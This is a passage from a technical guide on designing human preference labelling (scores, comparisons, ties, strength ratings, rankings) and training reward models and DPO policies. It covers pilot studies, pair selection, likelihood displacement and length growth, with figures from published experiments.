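Both assumptions need checking. An unknown threshold makes the estimate of the level unreliable, but it cancels out of the gap if it is the same for both responses. If strict annotators mark one response and lenient annotators mark the other, the difference in their standards looks like a difference in quality.

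The assumption of equal noise probably favours comparisons. A comparison involves two impressions, each with its own error, while a mark involves one impression and a standard. If the errors are Gaussian and independent and the standard is steady, a mark has half the noise variance of a comparison. One mark on each response then gives exactly as much information as one comparison of near-equal responses, and both require reading two responses. But seeing two responses side by side may make each impression more accurate, and experiments are needed to show which effect is larger.

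### Seven experiments on scoring and comparing

The best-known experiments, reported by Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016) in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, tested numerical scores against pairwise comparisons. The researchers recruited 100 people for each of seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay, and randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or compare pairs. They then turned the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive answers was higher, counting a tie as half an error.

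| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted scores | Median time, comparison task | Median time, scoring task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in paragraphs | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
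| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their figures show how often workers disagreed with one another.

Direct comparisons had the lower error in six of the seven tasks, but the advantage was large only for circles and piano notes, which people perceive directly. In the two tasks that involve reading text, which are the closest to judging a model's responses, comparisons were two points better in one and two points worse in the other. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the study, reported an error of 46% for converted distances and had comparisons ahead on taglines, with an error of 29% against 31%. Accounts that rely on those figures overstate the case for comparisons.

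The table doesn't show that a single comparison is quicker than a single score. The scoring task took between 1.4 and 2.3 times as long as the comparison task, but the two tasks probably didn't ask for the same number of judgements. Both used the same set of items, which the comparison task presented in pairs, and neither paper gives the number of comparisons per worker. If each item appeared in only one pair, ten piano notes would require ten scores but only five comparisons. The time per judgement would then be almost the same, at 13.4 seconds for a score and 13.2 for a comparison. For taglines, a score would take 34 seconds and a comparison 50.

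Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, did fix the number of judgements. They had 600 workers rate ten paintings by giving each painting one to five stars, by assigning each any positive whole number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. Stars and comparisons took similar time per question, so the comparisons took much longer in total. Workers then saw the three resulting rankings, without being told which method produced each, and preferred the one from comparisons 243 times and the one from stars 107 times. But the comparison ranking used 4.5 times as many judgements as the star ranking, and five star levels can't separate all ten paintings. Paintings also take only a moment to look at, whereas comparing two long answers probably takes longer than rating one.

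### Why scores do not automatically contain more

By the data-processing inequality, a well-known theorem, no calculation on a set of data can add information to it. Anyone can convert scores into comparisons by checking which score is higher, so it seems that scores should always hold at least as much information as comparisons.

The theorem applies to comparisons calculated from the scores. When an annotator compares two responses directly, the noise is different, with a standard deviation we call $\sigma$. If people compared by silently scoring both responses and subtracting, $\sigma$ would equal $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma_c$, where $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one score. Shah and colleagues conclude from their error rates that $\sigma$ is typically smaller.

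This doesn't yet show that comparisons are better, because converting scores to preferences discards their size. In the same Gaussian model, a comparison of near-equal responses estimates their gap with a variance of $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sigma^2$ per label, while one score for each response gives $2\sigma_c^2$. The comparison is more precise only if $\sigma$ is below about $1.13\,\sigma_c$. When $\sigma$ is between about $1.13\,\sigma_c$ and $1.41\,\sigma_c$, direct comparisons order the responses correctly more often than converted scores do, but the original scores estimate the gap more precisely.

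The calculation also assumes that all annotators use the scale the same way. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, observe that corrections for simple biases, such as one person always scoring a point too high, often work poorly because real miscalibration is more complicated. Any differences in how annotators use the scale add to $\sigma_c$ when different people score the two responses.

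Shah and colleagues also asked whether the answer depends on the size of the project. They studied the minimax error, which is the error of the best estimation method in the worst case. For $d$ items and a sufficiently large number $n$ of evenly spread labels, the average squared error per item is

$$\text{scores: } \sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{comparisons: between } b_\ell\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n} \text{ and } b_u\,\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

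The factors $b_\ell$ and $b_u$ depend on how widely the items' qualities are spread relative to the noise, but not on $d$ or $n$. In either format, doubling the number of labels halves the error, and doubling the number of items doubles the error. Changing these numbers therefore gives neither format an advantage, so a team can choose between the formats based on their noise levels, which it can measure on a small sample.

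The theorem doesn't establish where the dividing line lies. With qualities between −1 and 1 and $\sigma = 1$, the constants in the 2014 version give a $b_\ell$ of about 0.00002 and a $b_u$ of about 10,000. *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, by Lee and Courtade, later improved the lower limits. In practice, a direct calculation for the planned design, like the one above for two responses, is more useful than the general bounds.

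To test combined labels, Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and estimated the true values from their labels. On spelling, where the individual error rates were close, the squared errors were nearly equal, at 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for scores. Comparisons did better on piano notes, with 0.444 against 0.508, and much better on distances, with 0.168 against 0.330, but the distance result is doubtful. The distances estimated from scores agreed so poorly with the true order that about 46% of the pairs must have been reversed. That matches the individual error rate in the 2014 version but is hard to reconcile with the 20% in the revised version, which changed the individual rate and kept the same combined results.

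The choice of pairs also affects how precisely a team can estimate differences in quality. Suppose it has four responses of similar quality and can collect 60 comparisons. If it spreads them evenly over all six pairs, the estimated gap between any two responses has a variance of 0.2. If it compares only the first with the second, the second with the third, and the third with the fourth, errors accumulate along the chain, and the variance of the gap between the first and the last is 0.6. Shah and colleagues proved that the disadvantage of a chain grows with the number of items. Comparing every item with one common item avoids most of this disadvantage.

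### Six kinds of simulated feedback

Scores and comparisons are only two of the possible formats. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six in ten simulated control environments, including walking robots and motorway driving. A program that knew the true reward generated all the feedback:

- Ratings gave a short stretch of behaviour a number from 1 to 10.
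- Comparisons said which of two stretches was better.
- Demonstrations showed expert behaviour.
- Corrections replaced a stretch of behaviour with a better one from the same starting point.
- Descriptions gave a value to a whole group of similar situations and actions.
- Descriptive preferences said which of two such groups was better.

For each format, Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on about 10,000 pieces of feedback and then used it to train an agent. Other formats matched or beat comparisons across the environments. The two descriptive formats generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. When the researchers added noise, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions.

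These results are evidence against treating comparisons as the default, but they don't show which format gives the most value for the money spent on labelling. The experiment gave each format a similar number of labels and recorded no labelling time, since no person did any labelling. Each description contained the average true reward of a whole cluster of situations, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback is difficult to collect from people. They also chose the noise levels, so the greater robustness of descriptions depends partly on how they modelled human error.

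A reward model's accuracy only weakly predicted the agent's performance. In the Humanoid environment, some agents came close to expert performance even though their reward models correlated poorly with the true reward. A format that gives more information per hour about rewards should help, but a team still has to check that the trained policy improves.

### People who do not answer

Paid annotators usually finish what they start, whereas volunteers often don't. Hu, Ahn and Jasin (2026), in *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes*, studied this trade-off for companies that ask customers which products to put in a box. They cite average survey response rates of 29% online and 13% in apps, and research showing that longer questionnaires lower completion further. Their measure for comparing formats is the expected information per person asked:

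$$\text{questions per person} \times \text{completion rate} \times \text{information per answer}.$$

The last factor is the Fisher information of a rating. The model places a customer's opinion on a continuous scale, which thresholds divide into the available answers. Observing the opinion directly would give an information of 1. With the thresholds used in the simulations, a like/dislike answer about an item at the like/dislike threshold gives 0.64, and a five-point answer gives 0.91. For an item two units above that threshold, almost everybody clicks "like", and the figures fall to 0.13 and 0.46. Finer scales therefore help most with items clearly good or clearly bad.

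Hu and colleagues fitted the model to a public dataset of film ratings and found that a five-point answer carries about 1.7 times as much information as a like/dislike answer. With equally long questionnaires, the finer scale is worth using as long as it lowers completion by less than about 40%. The drop can be larger, as in a Netflix test where a thumbs-up or thumbs-down prompt drew about three times as many ratings as a five-star prompt. At that rate, the thumbs prompt collects nearly 1.8 times as much information in total.

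The factor of 1.7 applies to films, and a team should expect a different factor for model responses. The calculation also depends on the people who answer being typical users. If the simpler prompt attracts a different kind of user, the additional ratings may measure that group's taste instead.

Hu and colleagues point out that when a company only has to choose the best few items, errors matter only near the cutoff between chosen and rejected items. In their simulations, estimates of the value lost through wrong choices were off by about half when based on a format's average information over all items. Estimates based on its information at the cutoff were accurate to within about 7% for up to 100 answers per item. Similarly, if labels for language models will be used to choose between two good answers, a pilot full of pairs like A and D will measure the format's information on the wrong comparisons.

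### Running a pilot

The noise levels decide which format is better, and nobody can look them up for a new task. Shah and colleagues recommended in their 2014 paper that teams first collect a few labels in each format on items with known answers. A pilot for preference data can extend this to time and completion:

1. Choose 50 pairs of responses that resemble the ones in the planned dataset. Include ten pairs for which experts have already settled the answer, some of them with serious errors.
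2. Assign annotators to formats at random, and have each annotator use only one. In Checco and Demartini's experiment, workers' preferences leaned towards whichever method they had used last.
3. Collect about ten labels per item in each format. Record the time spent on every assigned item, including reading time and items that the annotator skips.
4. Fit one statistical model to all the labels, with a reward for each response, a threshold for the good-or-bad marks, and a separate noise level for each format. Setting the comparison noise to 1 puts every format in the same reward units.
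5. For each format, calculate the information about the reward gap per hour:

$$\text{information per hour} = \frac{60}{m} \times c \times I.$$

Here $m$ is the average number of minutes per assigned pair, $c$ is the share of pairs that come back with usable labels, and $I$ is the average information about the gap from one fully labelled pair. For comparisons, $I$ is the average of $p(1-p)$. For marks, it comes from the variance formula above, with each response's information divided by the square of the noise level. For scores, $I$ is half the information per response, which is $(b/s)^2$, where $b$ is the number of points the score rises per unit of reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of the remaining scatter.

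As a hypothetical example, suppose the pilot finds that good-or-bad marks have a noise level of 0.8 and an average $q(1-q)$ of 0.18, so $I = 0.18/0.64/2 = 0.14$. Suppose it also finds that scores rise by 0.6 points per unit of reward with a scatter of 0.9 points, so $I = (0.6/0.9)^2/2 = 0.22$.

| Format | Minutes per pair, $m$ | Usable share, $c$ | Information per pair, $I$ | Information per hour |
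|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 3.0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 3.6 |
| A score for each response | 3.8 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 3.0 |
| A mark on each response | 3.2 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 2.5 |

Scores give the most information per pair, but comparisons give the most per hour. The per-hour result is uncertain because the information in a score depends on the square of its noise level. If the true noise level of the scores were 0.66 instead of 0.8, they would match comparisons. The team should therefore repeat the calculation on random resamples of the 50 pairs, and treat two formats as equal if their order keeps changing.

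The expert-labelled pairs guard against mistaking consistent bias for accuracy. Annotators who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly, so the fitted model will estimate low noise. Consistent but biased AI judges can have the same effect. If a format scores well on information per hour but misses the serious errors in the expert pairs, its labels are precise but measure the wrong quality.

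The ranking also depends on what the team wants to learn. If it needs to know whether each response is acceptable, comparisons within a prompt don't show this, while the marks in this example provide about 10 units of information per hour about the level of individual responses. Formats that label individual passages or qualities take longer, and each quantity they measure needs its own entry in the table.

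With ten labels per pair in all three formats, this pilot would take about 83 hours of annotators' time. Choosing comparisons over marks would save 31% of the hours in the full run, so the pilot would save time overall if labelling the full run with marks would take more than about 270 hours.

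## Collecting and training on pairwise comparisons

A team using pairwise comparisons must decide which two responses to show annotators, whether to allow ties, and whether to ask how much better the preferred response is. Each decision affects the training loss, and through it the policy.

### Which two responses to show

The simplest procedure is to sample two responses from the current policy and show both to an annotator. Generating a response costs far less than having a person judge it, so a team can instead generate eight per prompt and pick the two most worth comparing.

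If the labels go straight into DPO, the quality of the preferred response matters most. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, used a reward model to sort the responses to each UltraFeedback prompt into five tiers. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations of tiers and scored it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of user instructions, correcting for response length.

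| Preferred response | Rejected response | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | | 12.7 |
| Low | Worst | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 33.6 |

Improving the winning response from low quality to the best added 10.7 points, while worsening the losing response from high quality to the worst added only 2.9. A better winner also widens the gap to a fixed loser, so Pan and colleagues separated the two effects. A wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the winners were identical, and better winners added 7.1 to 8.7 when the gap was held roughly constant.

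Their theory explains the asymmetry. It covers Pukdee and colleagues' case of two generators, here $\pi_w$ for winners and $\pi_l$ for losers, where the learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio between them. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta = 1$ and the losers come from the reference model, the right-hand side reduces to $\pi_w$, so the policy learns to write like the winners but no better. Using worse losers mostly changes the ratio for responses unlike the winners, where the ratio was already small.

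Teams that use existing datasets should therefore check that the responses marked as preferred are the better ones. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that, in four popular open datasets, a reward model gave the preferred response the higher score in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreement must come from the reward model's own errors. Still, their filtered mixture of five datasets beat the best of the five on key benchmarks, although it was 30% smaller. They also filtered by prompt quality and task type, so the gain doesn't come only from correcting the preference order.

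### Equal in reward, different in content

Pan and colleagues' results seem to conflict with the rule that near-equal pairs are the most informative. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, built on that rule a method that favours the pairs with the largest estimated $p(1-p)$ after each round of labels. In simulations with 100 items, it needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while randomly chosen pairs needed more than 17,500 to do better. Any two items could be compared in the simulations, whereas preference data usually contains a few responses to each of many prompts.

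The rule is incomplete, because two copies of the same answer are also equal in reward. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, describe each pair by a vector $g$, which measures how the reward gap implied by the policy changes as each parameter changes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the Fisher information that one label gives about the parameters is

$$p(1-p)\,g g^{\top}.$$

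The most informative pairs are close in reward but different in content. If annotators compare B with a paraphrase of B, the first factor is at its maximum but $g$ is almost zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the label. B and C are also close in reward, with $p = 0.62$, but B is correct and C is more complete, so a label on that pair helps determine how much correctness should count against completeness.

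Han and colleagues turned the second half of this rule into a selection criterion. They proved that with $n$ labels, the trained policy falls short of the best one by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma^{\dagger}\big).$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the average of $gg^{\top}$ over the chosen pairs, and $\Sigma^{\dagger}$ (its pseudoinverse) is large in the directions those pairs hardly test. The matrix $I$ measures how much each direction affects what the policy writes. A team can estimate the expression from the reference model before collecting any labels. The factor $p(1-p)$ is missing because the proof assumes bounded rewards, which means the factor changes only the constants.

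Han and colleagues selected 175 comparisons from 1,000 candidates to train GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. The selected pairs gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary ones. On Anthropic's dialogue data, selected subsets containing half or 60% of the 160,800 pairs also gave a higher win rate than arbitrary subsets of the same size. Arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and a simpler rule, such as picking two dissimilar responses, might do as well as their method.

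The remaining conflict comes from treating two jobs as one. Close pairs with different content help show what annotators value, while DPO training needs excellent winners and reliable labels. A team can do both by training a reward model on the close pairs, then using it to choose a strong winner and a clearly worse loser from a large pool of responses. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 model built their DPO pairs from the responses a reward model scored highest and lowest. A team without a reward model should compare good responses that differ in substance and let annotators say when the choice is close.

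### Ties and "both bad"

Bradley-Terry has no place for a tie. In 1967 Rao and Kupper added one by supposing that a judge declares a tie whenever the perceived difference is below a threshold $\alpha$. For a reward gap $\delta$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma(\delta-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 1-\sigma(\delta-\alpha)-\sigma(-\delta-\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = \log 3$, equal responses tie half the time. A beats B in 47.5% of labels, ties in 41.5% and loses in 11%. If the threshold is known, the Fisher information about the gap is as follows.

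| Pair | Forced choice | Ties allowed and modelled | Ties allowed, then discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal responses | 0.250 | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| A and B | 0.197 | 0.273 | 0.178 |
| A and D | 0.045 | 0.113 | 0.020 |

A tie option adds information, especially for unequal pairs, because the absence of ties is evidence of a large gap. Discarding ties loses this information and distorts estimates from the remaining labels. A wins 81% of the remaining labels for A and B, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would estimate a gap of 1.47 instead of 1.

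Chen and colleagues built two tie-aware versions of DPO, one using the Rao-Kupper model and the other a similar model that Davidson proposed in 1970. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) uses the Rao-Kupper model to train reward models. When a pair is labelled a tie, the tie-aware DPO losses push the implied reward gap towards zero. Chen and colleagues tested them on translation and summarisation. They had no ties labelled by annotators, so they used the pairs with the closest scores from an automatic metric or an earlier DPO model. Adding these pairs with a nominal winner made ordinary DPO worse. The tie-aware versions did about as well as DPO trained only on clear pairs, and stayed closer to the reference model.

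A simpler method gives a tie the label 0.5, halfway between a loss (0) and a win (1). Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that a reward model doesn't need to predict ties, so the extra threshold is unnecessary. They replaced a growing share of 32,768 clear pairs with ties and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. For a Gemma model, accuracy was 83.2% with no ties, 84.9% with a quarter ties and 82.4% with three quarters ties. For a Llama model, it stayed between 75.5% and 77.5%. The ties were therefore roughly as useful as the clear labels they replaced. When trained only on ties, both models did no better than chance, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly.

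Pairs labelled "both bad" need separate treatment. Suppose both responses to the warfarin question call the combination safe, but one is more polite. A forced choice would train the policy to imitate a dangerous answer. A pairwise loss can represent the two responses as equal, but not as unacceptable. Since the quality of the preferred responses limits what DPO can achieve, the team should leave such pairs out of DPO and generate new responses. The team can keep the judgements as two unpaired "bad" labels.

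### Asking how much better

Many annotation forms offer answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". Liu and colleagues read each answer as an estimate $z$ of the share of people who would prefer the first response. They suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75%. With $\Delta$ for the model's current reward gap (in DPO, $\beta$ times the difference in log-ratios), the loss is

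$$\mathcal{L} = -z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta).$$

Setting $z = 1$ gives the ordinary loss. The push on the gap $\Delta$ is the negative derivative of the loss, $z - \sigma(\Delta)$. At the start of DPO training $\Delta = 0$, so a hard label gives a push of $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and a soft label of 0.7 gives $0.7 - 0.5 = 0.2$. Ten hard labels split seven to three would also give an average push of 0.2.

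Training on the hard label always widens the gap $\Delta$, whereas training on the soft label widens it only until $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.7$, at a gap of 0.85, and narrows it beyond that point. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gap of 0.85 corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 8.5.

The developers of Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) used strength differently. Their reward-model loss subtracted a margin from the gap:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta - m).$$

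In one version, $m$ was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". The table compares the pushes, and a positive number means that the push widens the gap.

| Current gap $\Delta$ | Hard label | Soft label of 0.7 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.73 |
| 0.85 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.27 |

When a preference is slight, the soft label weakens the usual training push to score the preferred response higher, while the margin strengthens it. Llama 3's developers also collected four levels of preference strength, but according to Liu and colleagues, they merged the top two levels and discarded comparisons rated at the lower two.

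Both methods require someone to choose the numbers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead learn them from the data by extending the Rao-Kupper model from one threshold to one for each step of the scale. They trained reward models from three base models on two human-labelled datasets with a seven-point scale. Averaged over the six combinations, RewardBench accuracy was 78.5% for learned thresholds (the same in both directions), 76.8% for a loss scaled by strength, 75.4% for margins and 73.8% for soft labels. Learned thresholds scored highest in only three of the six combinations, so they did better on average but not consistently.

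Soft labels did much better in Liu and colleagues' own experiments. Moving from two levels to five raised RewardBench accuracy from 76.7% to 81.0% for Llama and from 82.4% to 85.8% for Gemma. But they generated the labels from a reward model's probabilities, so they knew what probability each level represented, while Afsharrad and colleagues had to assign probabilities to real annotators' verbal ratings. A team can measure these probabilities by having ten people judge the same few hundred pairs and checking how often the others agree with someone who answers "slightly better".

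Annotators also differ in how freely they say "much better". *ResponseRank* avoids the need for a common scale. It ranks comparisons by strength of preference within groups, such as one annotator's comparisons, and trains the reward model to reproduce those rankings. In simulations that used response time to measure strength, it matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% of the data. None of these methods makes "much better" mean the same on every prompt, so the problem that the impossibility theorem identifies with trade-offs between prompts remains.

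### What the DPO loss leaves free

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose the reference model gives A, B, C and D 25% each, $\beta = 1$, and the only label is that B is better than C.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.69 |
| Policy 1 | 61% | 22% | 14% | 3% | 0.47 |
| Policy 2 | 3% | 22% | 14% | 61% | 0.47 |

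Policy 1 is the best policy for the true rewards, but Policy 2, which mostly gives the wrong and rude answer, has the same loss. Under both policies, the preferred response has become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

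A DPO update can make the winning response less probable, because responses share a neural network's parameters and lowering the loser's probability can also lower that of a similar winner. If every response had its own adjustable score, an update on a single pair would always make the winner more probable. Razin and colleagues showed the problem with one prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. The update moves the model's output along the difference between the vectors that represent the two words. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the one for "No" removes much of their shared negative meaning, and the resulting vector can point towards "Yes".

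For longer responses they derived a similarity score from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each token. If $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the winner and the loser, the score (CHES, for centered hidden embedding similarity) is

$$\text{CHES} = s_w\cdot s_l - \lVert s_w\rVert^2.$$

A high CHES score predicts a large fall in the preferred response's probability. When subsets of UltraFeedback were ranked by CHES score, the order exactly matched their order by severity of displacement for every model tested. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict severity.

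Displacement also occurs in ordinary training runs. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives average log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium on 100 dialogue pairs:

| Pass through the data | Preferred | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Training succeeded as measured by the loss, but the average log-probability of a preferred response fell by 61. That run made a thousand passes over the data, far more than normal, but *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports severe falls for a significant portion of 92,900 preferred summaries after a single pass with Llama 3 8B. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports such falls on test data too, so they aren't confined to memorised pairs.

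Some decline in the winners' probability is expected. If the winners resemble what the reference model already writes, their average log-ratio has to fall as the policy moves away from that model, because the average log-ratio over the reference model's own responses is minus a KL divergence. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step also lowers the probability of a response whose true win rate is below the rate the policy implies.

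Razin and colleagues saw the clearest harm when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge preferred refusals, so no pair rewarded compliance over refusal. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, which made the training pairs very similar. DPO reduced the share of training prompts that Llama 3 8B Instruct refused from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the share that Gemma 2B refused from 80.5% to 54.8%.

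Mathematics is also vulnerable, because few responses to a problem are correct, so any probability a correct response loses is likely to go to wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four 2024–2025 papers in which DPO tended to reduce performance on mathematics and reasoning. This drop is avoidable, though. In Djuhera and colleagues' experiments, DPO on the open TuluDPO dataset raised a Llama model's score on the MATH benchmark from 12.1% to 22.7%.

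### Length growth

A response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, so small per-token changes add up in long responses. Raising each token's log-probability by 0.05 adds 2.5 to the log-ratio of a 50-token response and 10 to that of a 200-token one. When the preferred responses tend to be longer, DPO can reduce its loss by making patterns typical of long responses more likely, and the policy becomes wordier whether or not the extra text helps.

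Two methods from 2024 counter this. Park and colleagues added length normalisation to the DPO objective. SimPO drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, with a target margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(a_w - a_l) - \gamma\big), \qquad a_i = \frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{|y_i|}.$$

Here $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in response $y_i$, and $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the per-token averages for the winner and the loser. Normalisation removes the advantage longer responses have in the loss, but it can't correct for annotators' preference for long answers. A team should also check how often the longer response wins and, if the share is high, add pairs in which a good short response wins.

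Razin and colleagues noticed that the losing response is often the longer one in pairs with high CHES scores, while pairs with low scores tend to have longer winners. Filtering on the raw score would therefore favour long winners, so they used a length-normalised version.

### Remedies for displacement

Filtering the data worked best in the refusal experiment. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest normalised CHES scores, and DPO then raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results. Most of the retained pairs paired a refusal with a compliant answer. Pairs made by editing a single passage are at the opposite extreme, because their two texts are almost identical.

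The usual change to the loss adds an imitation term that directly rewards the winner's probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

In Razin and colleagues' experiment, this prevented the fall in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that the winners' probability declined little with a length-normalised DPO loss and such a term, but there was no run without the term, so the result doesn't show that the term was responsible. The term's benefit also depends on the quality of the winners, since it raises the probability of bad winners as readily as good ones.

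Limiting the gap is less reliable. IPO, a variant of DPO, uses a squared loss that aims for a fixed gap, but Razin and colleagues still observed displacement. A policy can reach a fixed gap by lowering the probability of both responses. *SLIME* (Afanasyev and Iov, 2026) therefore combines a limit on the gap with an imitation term and a penalty that stops the tokens of rejected responses from becoming extremely improbable. That penalty protects the correct grammar and partial reasoning that rejected responses often contain.

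Another option is to keep a fixed set of excellent winners and draw fresh losers from the current policy throughout training. Lowering the probability of a policy's own samples has almost no average effect while $\beta$ is small, so training mainly pushes the policy towards the winners. Pan and colleagues found that this version of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 35.8 for imitating the same winners. A team that already has excellent answers may therefore gain little from comparing them with the policy's own.

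### What to log during training

The loss and the share of correctly ordered pairs can both improve while the policy gets worse. The following measurements, taken on both training and held-out pairs, help detect this.

| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average log-ratio of winners and of losers, logged separately | Both fall while the gap grows |
| The lowest tenth of the winners' log-ratios | A few winners collapse behind a stable average |
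| Winners' log-ratio per token, by similarity of the pair | The fall is concentrated in near-identical pairs |
| Implied reward gap on pairs that annotators called ties | Large gaps in either direction |
| KL divergence from the reference model on fresh responses | A rise without better responses |
| Length of fresh responses to a fixed set of prompts | Growth without better content |
| Refusals, correct answers and serious errors in fresh responses | Any change for the worse |

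The gap on ties shows whether the policy has learned to strongly favor one response when annotators can't tell the two apart. In one of Chen and colleagues' translation experiments, DPO trained only on clear pairs produced gaps on tied pairs that averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 13.2. Training with the Rao-Kupper model cut the standard deviation to 1.3.

When the winners' log-ratios fall, the model has become less likely to produce those responses, and the team has to sample new ones to see what has become more likely instead. If the new responses are as good or better, training can continue. If they are worse, the team should return to an earlier checkpoint, remove the pairs whose two responses are most similar, and add the imitation term before training again.

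## Collecting and training on rankings of several responses

An annotator who compares two of the four leap-year responses leaves the other two unjudged. Ranking all four takes longer but orders all six pairs. How much the extra comparisons help depends on how much the pairs overlap and how the team turns the ranking into a loss.

### The Plackett-Luce model

Under the Plackett-Luce model, the labeller repeatedly picks the best remaining response. For $K$ responses, with $y_1$ ranked first and $y_K$ ranked last, the ranking has probability

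$$P(y_1 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley-Terry model. In the running example, a labeller picks A from all four responses 61% of the time, B from the remaining three 57% of the time, and C over D 82% of the time. Multiplying these gives a 29% probability for the ranking A, B, C, D. This is the most likely of the 24 possible orders, followed by A, C, B, D at 19%. About seven in ten labellers will return a ranking other than the most likely one, even if they all do the job properly.

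A reward model learns from rankings by minimising the average negative logarithm of this probability. For the ranking A, B, C, D, a model that gives the true rewards has a loss of 1.25, and one that gives all four responses the same reward has a loss of 3.18.

The listwise version of DPO replaces each reward with $\beta$ times the log-ratio. The unknown $Z(x)$ multiplies the top and bottom of every fraction by the same factor, so it cancels again:

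$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{\beta h_\theta(x,y_j)}}\right].$$

If annotators rank only their top $m$ responses, the sum stops after $m$ terms.

### What a ranking is worth

A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise orders, but these orders are not independent evidence. An annotator who overrates one response makes a single error that affects all three pairs containing it. Fisher information, used earlier for single comparisons, measures how much information the ranking provides after accounting for this overlap.

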